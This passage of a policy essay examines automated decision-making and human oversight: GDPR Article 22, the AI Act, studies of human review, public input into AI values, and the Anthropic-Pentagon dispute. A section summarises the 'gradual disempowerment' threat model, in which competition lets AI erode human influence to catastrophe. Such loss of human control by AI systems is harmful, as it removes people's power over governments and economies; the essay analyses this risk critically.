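Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping their housing benefit would. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A welfare office would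 probably rely on a law, so its claimants' protection would depend on the safeguards in that law.

In his legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Thomas Helbing reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. He says its aim is to protect people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". This argument about dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

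Some lawmakers want to loosen these rules. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new version as more permissive, replacing a general ban with safeguards. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the European Commission also wants to move away from the ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the Commission's change. The member states agreed their position in October. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should agree its own in February, and the two sides will then negotiate. Article 22 remains in force in the EU until they finish.

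Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border guards can be exempt. The EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed, so these duties will apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

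Both laws work best if people who can overrule a machine do so when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Researchers have tested whether people do this, with mostly discouraging results.

### Does a human check make decisions more accurate?

Huq begins with a case that seems to favour human review. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious official looked into the result.

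Huq grants that the case is troubling but thinks it is misleading. An official who reviews many cases will correct some errors and make new ones, so he thinks the right measure is the total number of errors, not what happened to Taylor. He cites several studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also cites the US Supreme Court's 2005 decision to make the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

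Letting only the people who lose their case ask for a human review would not solve the problem, in Huq's view. People with money and education may be more likely to appeal than people with good cases, and the official has no easy way to tell who is lying. Huq would spend the effort on improving the data and auditing the software. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that doesn't depend on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards. (This is looser than calibration in the fairness research.)

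Huq is right about the arithmetic, but appeals can reveal faults in the software as well as correct individual cases. If 600 honest households lose their rent money because the software misreads quarterly wages, their complaints may be the quickest way to discover the bug, since an auditor might not think to test quarterly records. Huq also accepts that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, and his argument is weakest for those.

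The best-known evidence that machines can beat human judges comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on several years of arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would miss their court hearings if released. Such a model is hard to compare with judges because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but differed in strictness. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose which of them to also jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

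In the simulations in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", using a model to decide which defendants to jail before trial could cut failures to appear in court by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. These large gains assume that courts follow the model. Judges may also care about things the model doesn't account for, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

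In human review, a person and a machine decide together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on such combinations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better.

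These experiments used older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while combinations of people and AI did well at creating content, and that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a much larger, automatically updated successor to the 2024 work. It found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 measurements. In the 171 measurements where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

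That comparison is demanding, because an employer has to guess in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, the results don't support the idea that adding a person is always the safe option.

People reviewing AI output seem to make two opposite mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The paper also cites a finding that people discount AI advice when it is right. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *The EU AI Act looks to implement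 human oversight*, a forum post, calls this an accuracy-trust paradox, in which more capable systems are harder to supervise. Article 14 of the Act acknowledges over-reliance, but making people aware of it may not prevent it.

### 100,000 benefit decisions

An invented example shows when review helps. Suppose software decides 100,000 housing benefit applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong. A review takes an official an hour, costs £30 and makes the applicant wait another 20 days. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions they see but also overturn 1% of the right ones.

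If officials review every case, they correct 2,000 of the 5,000 errors and make 950 new ones. If they review only the 10,000 cases that the software flags as uncertain, and 3,000 of the errors are among those cases, they correct 1,200 errors and make 70 new ones.

| | Software alone | Review of every case | Review of flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 3,950 | 3,870 |
| Cost of reviews | £0 | £3 million | £300,000 |
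| People who wait another 20 days | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| People whose case no official sees | 100,000 | 0 | 90,000 |

Reviewing every case leaves more errors than reviewing a tenth of them. In the other 90,000 cases, the software is right so often that officials do slightly more harm than good. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *o* is the share of right decisions that they overturn, then review reduces the number of errors only when:

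***e* > *o*/(*o* + *c*)**

With these figures, the threshold is about 2.4%. If engineers reduced the software's error rate to 2%, reviewing every case would raise the number of errors from 2,000 to 2,180.

The office needs only facts up to this point, but choosing between the columns requires a value judgement. Compared with using software alone, reviewing the flagged cases costs about £265 and adds 177 days of waiting for each error it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the errors are, and wrongly refusing a family its rent does a different harm from wrongly paying it.

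Choosing to review every case is more purely a value choice. It costs £2.7 million more than reviewing only the flagged cases, makes another 90,000 people wait and prevents no errors overall. An office that still prefers it must think that having an official look at each application is worth £30 and a 20-day wait, and measuring error rates could not prove it wrong. The office could also review a case whenever the applicant asks, which would at least let applicants decide whether they can wait.

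The example assumes that the software flags most of its mistakes as uncertain, but software can also rate a wrong answer as certain. If it misread quarterly wages as monthly ones, it would not flag the error, so the households that most needed an official might never see one.

### Who answers for the decision

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He says the policies therefore make matters worse by making faulty tools seem safe. They also let an agency or a software company blame the official who approved the decision. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to show that it is suitable for the job and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

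Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment benefit rulings shows how incentives can discourage people from disagreeing with the software. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state wanted to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a recommendation. A human referee who agrees with it signs and issues the decision, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

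Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the software. But it also means that agreeing takes five minutes while disagreeing takes longer and starts an inquiry, so a busy referee will be tempted to sign. In the worked example, five-minute reviews would need about five officials instead of sixty. Every decision would still have an official's name on it and would look accountable, though nobody would have had time to check the evidence.

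Accountability may not require a person to review every case, though. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, alongside rules for whole systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, relies more on oversight of the whole system. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on each model's purpose, tests and updates, and courts to defer to agencies that audit their models properly. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

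Caputo has good reason to worry about how much time and work accountability takes. He argues that American government has become hard to follow partly because of the procedures meant to keep it accountable. A recent change to a single number in the air pollution rules took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Accountability can justify some inefficiency, but an office should still look for the least burdensome arrangement that gives people a real answer. An audit could show claimants that the software is generally reliable, but a woman whose rent had stopped would need something like Kaminski and Urban's right to find out why.

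### The worth of a human judge

If neither accuracy nor accountability requires a person in every case, the argument for requiring one depends on the value of being judged by a human. Huq doubts that people always find a human decision more dignified, especially in busy courts and welfare offices, where an official may judge them within minutes, dislike them and discuss their failings in front of others. They might avoid this with a machine. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

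He also suspects that people may want a human out of habit, and that what seems cold today will seem ordinary to our children. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly suggests that people may one day demand that AI make government decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Article 22 has protected neither accuracy nor dignity, and wants laws that give people more control over their lives in other ways.

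Human decisions may be deeply flawed, but Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that judging a person involves emotional and moral considerations that judging a pipe does not. They think arguments for automation that rest on human failings overlook this. Tasioulas raises a similar consideration when he objects that machine judges are not fellow citizens.

Huq's points show that not everyone wants a human judge, but some people may still have good reason to want one, and the setting seems to matter a great deal. Someone facing ten years in prison may want to be condemned only by a person who could imagine being in the dock, while someone applying for £40 a week may just want the money quickly and without questions about a divorce. Huq also says that hope for mercy can't support a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy. That is true of any single claimant,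 but a society could still decide to keep officials who can show mercy, for instance over a mother's grocery money.

### Automation across the economy

Employers face the same choice as the welfare office, but they mostly compare their own costs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that a machine that takes over a job displaces the worker but also makes production cheaper, which can create jobs elsewhere as people spend what they save. The size of the second effect depends on how much better the machine is than the worker. They are most worried about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to adopt but raise productivity only a little.

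Suppose a worker costs an employer £20 an hour and a machine can do the job for £19. The employer saves £1 an hour, while the worker loses a wage. A machine that cost £2 would displace the same worker but free £18 to spend on other things. So a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Taxes on wages can encourage employers to use mediocre machines. If £5 of the £20 is tax, the employer saves £1 an hour, but the worker loses £15 and the treasury loses £5, at least until the worker finds another job.

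AI can now do much more of the work that employers might automate. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

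If an agent succeeds on two projects in five, someone still has to find out which ones succeeded. If a client needs an expert to tell good work from bad, the cost of checking may use up much of the saving, and the technology would then be "so-so" however impressive it was. That could change soon if the success rate keeps rising at roughly this pace.

American workers are already receiving a smaller share of the country's income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year their share has been below half since records began in 1929.

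Labour's share of income has fallen, but that doesn't show that AI is responsible. The share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots existed. It can also fall without any worker losing a job or taking a pay cut, because it falls whenever profits, rents or other incomes grow faster than pay. The AI boom might have contributed just by raising the profits of companies that sell chips. To show that automation caused the fall, economists would need to find that pay or employment fell most in the occupations where firms had adopted AI, and rule out other explanations.

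### Automation that nobody chose

So far, someone has always been able to decide how much to automate. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this may stop being true. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks. An organisation that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply will tend to lose to its rivals. People who no longer earn much then have less money and bargaining power to influence governments, which also compete with one another.

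Kulveit and colleagues think present trends and incentives could gradually erode human influence to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event.

A simple game shows how competition can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose the owners of two insurance companies both believe that a person should decide every claim, though they also want to make money. Each owner scores the possible outcomes like this, counting both profit and principle:

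| | Rival keeps human reviewers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps human reviewers | 10 | 3 |
| Owner automates | 13 | 7 |

Each owner does better by automating, whatever the rival does. Both therefore automate and get 7 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would each have got if both had kept their reviewers. Customers may still gain from lower premiums.

This is a problem for the claim that the risk lies in human value choices. If one owner came to care more about human judgement, but not enough to accept the losses, both companies would still automate. If that owner cared enough to keep the reviewers, the company might go out of business and leave the market to its rival. The view that the risk is technical has a similar problem. Perfectly obedient software wouldn't help, and might speed up automation, because companies would have one less reason to hesitate.

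A rule that binds both companies would help. Each owner could vote for it without changing any of their values, because it would remove the penalty for acting on them. Article 22 partly does this, because every insurer in the EU has to bear the cost. This argument for a right to a human decision doesn't depend on the accuracy of any single review, and Huq's argument about errors doesn't refute it. The rule is weaker against competitors outside the EU, and Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing the danger would require both regulation and international coordination.

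So the level of automation can still be a choice, but people can only make it together. This strengthens Grigera's complaint about the word "we", because a worker, a manager or even a small country may have no real say over the level, while a large group of governments might.

The argument also relies on assumptions that could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. People may interrupt this process. Flint's residents got rid of a tool that worked, and Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check. But these were decisions by single cities with no rival to fear, and residents of both could still vote out the officials in charge. A strike also works only while an employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence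 comes from, a binding rule will be easier to win while most people still have jobs.

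## How deep disagreement about values runs, and who may settle it

Enough people have to agree before they can make binding rules about automation, what AI systems may do, or whom those systems should serve. If people's values are too far apart for that, somebody will have to impose an answer on everyone else, which makes value choices look like a very serious risk. If people mostly agree, the trouble is more likely to come from bad engineering, or from companies and governments that ignore what the public wants.

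### Shared words, different meanings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, written by companies, governments and charities, and found eleven recurring principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six each appeared in fewer than half.

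These counts make the agreement look deeper than it is. Depending on the document, "transparency" can mean publishing source code, admitting a system's limits, or disclosing who has invested in it. "Justice" can mean less biased software, a right to appeal, or a fair share of the money AI makes. The imaginary welfare office could publish all its code, call itself transparent, and still not tell a woman why her rent money had stopped.

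Jobin and colleagues also found that remedies varied with who proposed them. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits to make AI more transparent, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. Some remedies conflict. Collecting more data about minorities can make a model less biased, but people who control their own data may refuse to share it. It remained unclear which principle should take priority in such cases.

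In other ways, the counts could exaggerate disagreement. Only 14 documents mention sustainability, but its absence from the other 70 may not mean anyone opposed it. The sample is also lopsided. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the guidelines, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

### The Moral Machine

For *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where members of the public decided whom a driverless car should hit if it couldn't avoid a crash. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most participants chose to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

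The countries formed three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian and Muslim-majority countries. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. Most of these differences are in how strong a preference is, which is a milder disagreement than wanting opposite things.

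Critics object, with good reason, that the participants were volunteers who found the website, many of them young, male and well educated, and that the site made people choose between victims. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, and most did for characteristics such as sex and social status. So the original design probably created some of the preferences it measured.

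Even a perfect survey wouldn't show that the majority should get its way. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already said that cars must not choose victims by age, although most people on the website would have saved the young. The commission could know what the public preferred and still think that preference was wrong.

### Asking the public to write a constitution

More than a billion people use AI, so researchers have started to ask the public how chatbots should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes.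 They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score:

**score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree**

A statement got into the public's constitution if it scored at least about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% support in both groups. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one scores 0.57 and fails, even though about 83% of all participants support it.

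The smaller group had something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates that group's power when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". But a model that follows the resulting principles applies them to everybody, including the people who voted against them.

The participants agreed about a lot. The median score was 0.70, the score a statement would get if about 84% of each group supported it. But some of this agreement was easy to reach. Hardly anybody objects to an AI being respectful, and participants didn't have to say what it should give up to be respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

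They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and maths. It explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. People who compared the two models in conversation found little difference.

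The researchers also dropped the suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity, because chatbots at the time couldn't report anything. An agent with an email account can, and people now disagree about whether it should.

Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that the public wrote, but the company still chose which ones to keep. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), it adopted only one of them in its later models.

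### OpenAI's survey and its successor

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to deliberately contentious questions. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

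The 80% figure is hard to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the questions, and all the participants could read English.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises what OpenAI did with the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because people could use it to target voters on a huge scale. It put off a decision on erotica for adults.

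OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the tailored political content. Participants considered each request on its own, but a persuasive message that is harmless when one person asks for it could do a lot of harm when a campaign sends a different version to each of ten million voters. Still, participants in a consultation can only advise if the organiser can overrule the result.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published the participants' reasons. For each question, participants had rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. One question came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants didn't want the model to help, even within the law. They wanted it to state a clear moral objection to discrimination,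 but also to stay neutral and non-judgmental.

Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter list for each question by keeping up to four popular criteria that didn't conflict. For the manager's question, the short list contains neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. It is a reasonable summary of what people agreed on, but anyone who read only the short list would miss the disagreement.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. The researchers used the criteria to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Their predictions were right a little over 60% of the time for individuals and about 75% of the time for the crowd's overall ranking, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowds are easier to predict. If six people in ten prefer answer A, predicting A is right for the crowd but wrong for four of the ten people. So a company can truthfully say that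 its model matches what "the public" wants while many users would prefer something else.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a collection of chatbot preferences from 1,500 people, and concludes that the industry's pursuit of one aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". This conclusion seems too strong as a claim about morality, since people may prefer different answers because of their length or friendliness.

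Researchers are also testing whether AI can make public consultation cheaper. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests three methods. In the first, participants discuss a policy with AI agents that play the public, governments and companies. In the second, an agent interviews each participant and then takes part in the discussion for them. In the third, one agent interviews everyone and writes the policy alone. Using agents this way might let a company consult millions of people, but someone who only gives an interview never hears an argument that could change their mind, and can't object to how the agent used their words.

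### Disagreements that need no settlement

Many disagreements about how chatbots should behave don't need a single answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. One user can ask for blunt criticism without affecting another who wants gentle encouragement.

Letting each person choose an answer doesn't work when that answer affects other people. A claimant can't choose a personal fraud cutoff, and a voter can't opt out of an election that other people have manipulated. The share of questions on which people agree is therefore a poor measure of danger. People could agree on 99% of what a chatbot should say and still disagree about whom the police may watch.

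The surveys mostly covered conversations, where disagreement matters least. Broad surveys of hopes and fears don't show how people would handle harder trade-offs either. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared that AI would take people's jobs, while 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Someone can hold both views without having decided how many job losses they would accept in exchange for a cure.

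### Three routes to fair principles

Gabriel argued in 2020 that people who need a common answer can look for one without first agreeing on the true moral theory. In his view, they need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and he considered three ways to find them.

One way for people with different values to agree is through what the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which they support the same principle for different reasons. A Christian may oppose torture because people are made in God's image, and an atheist because it causes terrible suffering. Gabriel suggested human rights as a possible basis for such a consensus on AI.

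Many moral traditions support human rights, which would rule out some of the worst uses of AI, such as hunting down dissidents. Human rights are less useful for finer questions. A right to social security doesn't determine whether a welfare office should count £30 of groceries as income. Governments also rank values differently. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes the European Union's approach as centred on fundamental rights and China's as centred on social stability and state security. The EU and China could both endorse safety as a principle and then disagree about whether a protest threatened it.

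Rawls also proposed the second route, which is to choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who you will be. Someone who might be rich or poor has no selfish reason to favour either group.

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, with 2,508 people in five experiments. In each group, some members had better positions than others. Participants chose between an AI assistant that would help the worst-off member and one that would maximize the group's total by helping those already doing well. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

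The people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose the assistant that helped the worst-off. They also cited fairness more often when explaining their choices. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately accounted for the difference. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely to keep their first choice, even when changing it would have benefited them.

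This is encouraging, because a fair procedure is only useful if people accept the result once they know what they lose by it. But participants in the experiments chose between two principles, and the stakes were small. People can also disagree behind a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both used one, but Harsanyi concluded that a rational person would choose whatever gives people the highest average welfare, and Rawls rejected that conclusion.

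Behind the veil of ignorance, a person who could be in any of the welfare office's 100,000 households has a 1.7% chance of wrongly losing their rent money if the cutoff is 80, and a 0.4% chance if it is 90. The veil makes it harder to ignore the households that would wrongly lose money, but it doesn't determine how much extra fraud to accept in exchange for a lower risk. It also doesn't determine who should be included behind it, and including future generations could reverse the answer to Bostrom's question about how fast to build superintelligence.

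### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The third route is *social choice*, which means combining people's actual judgements by some rule, such as a vote. The best-known obstacle is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It says that when at least two people rank three or more options, no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings people might submit, and the group's ranking is always consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
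- If everybody prefers A to B, the group does too.
- How the group ranks A and B depends only on how people rank those two options.
- Nobody is a dictator whose preferences always win.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens vote on what the welfare office should do about money from relatives:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
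| Group 1 | Ignore it | Count half | Count all of it |
| Group 2 | Count half | Count all of it | Ignore it |
| Group 3 | Count all of it | Ignore it | Count half |

Two groups out of three prefer ignoring the money to counting half of it, and two out of three prefer counting half to counting all of it. But two out of three also prefer counting all of it to ignoring it. Each option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

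The cycle depends on group 3, which likes the compromise of counting half least, perhaps because of the extra paperwork. If that group ranked the compromise second, it would beat both other options. A vote on the fraud cutoff would probably also produce a clear winner. The possible cutoffs lie on a line, and if everybody prefers cutoffs closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but people's actual rankings may cause no trouble.

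The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions. It also covers only rankings. If people can report how strongly they feel, a rule can add up the strengths, although somebody then has to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, and voters may exaggerate. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in the public constitution by scoring each statement separately instead of ranking the principles. As a result, the model got no guidance when two principles conflicted.

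### The regress

Someone has to choose the procedure, and that is a value choice too. Huang and colleagues decided who counted as the public, which example statements to show first, and how much support a statement needed. A simple majority rule would have let in statements that the smaller group disliked. If people need a fair procedure to choose this one, they will need another to choose that, and so on forever.

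One reply is that people who disagree about a result can often agree on how to reach it. Politicians who lose an election usually think the voters were wrong, but they leave office anyway. Another reply is that the choice of procedure may make little difference. Researchers can check this by trying several procedures. In *CoVal*, the full list of criteria and the short one put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time, so shortening the list changed little. But both lists came from the same participants, and inviting different people might have changed more.

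In practice the regress stops somewhere. The drafters of the US constitution, for example, bypassed a rule that all thirteen states had to approve any change to the terms of their union. People came to accept the new document anyway, partly because they could amend it. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it only applies to procedures that people have accepted and can change. A company that surveys the public and then makes its own decision can't use that defence.

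### Companies as lawmakers

For now, companies decide most of what their models value. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* announced a constitution that "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude.

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. Any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company rejects the idea that a clever enough model could work out the right behaviour by itself, because in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". This is a notable concession from an AI company, since it means somebody would still have to choose even if models became more capable.

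The word "constitution" can mislead, because a country's constitution limits its rulers, whereas Anthropic's guides the model, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Publishing the document still helps outsiders tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or a policy, and lets them complain about the policy. But users can't vote out the people who wrote it. Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports that only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's poll trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

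*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with their own national models should have the public draft, test and revise the rules those models follow. It argues that this would give a model a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI can't have. This may be true in a country with free elections and a free press. Elsewhere, a government could use the same method to spread propaganda to its citizens through the model, and use the public consultation to make it look legitimate.

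### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company and a government can also disagree about who has the final word. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

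Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

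The dispute did not begin with a malfunction, and under the counterfactual test, better engineering with the same values would not have prevented it. Some of the case against autonomous weapons is technical, since an unreliable system may kill the wrong people, and engineers could in principle answer that objection. But they couldn't answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill, or that a government shouldn't watch its whole population even if it could do so without mistakes.

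There would have been no court case if the government had accepted the two limits or Anthropic had dropped them. This makes the dispute one of the clearest examples of a conflict over a value choice, although it is at least as much about power as about moral disagreement. Many people who dislike mass surveillance might still not want a company to decide what the army may do.

Both sides have a serious argument about authority. Voters elected the government and can remove it, and an army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change how its tools behave. In court, the government has treated a company's power to shape its model's values as a danger in itself, even when the company uses it to forbid something most people would want forbidden. But a business can normally refuse work it thinks is wrong, and a government that punishes a company for saying so will discourage others from speaking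 up.

In both rulings, the judges were deciding whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could answer that larger question by passing a law that applied to every supplier. Anthropic would then have less reason to write limits on these uses into its contracts, and people the government wanted to watch could at least vote against the legislators who allowed the surveillance.

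## What documented harms show about causes

The Pentagon and Anthropic are arguing mainly about what the military might do with Claude in future. Past harms are easier to study because investigators can question the people who built a system and count the people it hurt. Four cases have had unusually thorough investigations: a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt debt recovery scheme, the grades English students received in 2020, and American software that chose which patients got extra medical help.

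### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for low-income families. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a model to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked. The developers built it by comparing past applications that were correct with ones that weren't. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payments to the highest scorers while a civil servant reviewed the file without being able to see why the model had flagged it.

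Most of the damage came afterwards. If parents had forgotten a signature or paid their own share of the fees late, the authorities could demand back all their benefits. If someone they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they also assumed that person had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, the penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care.

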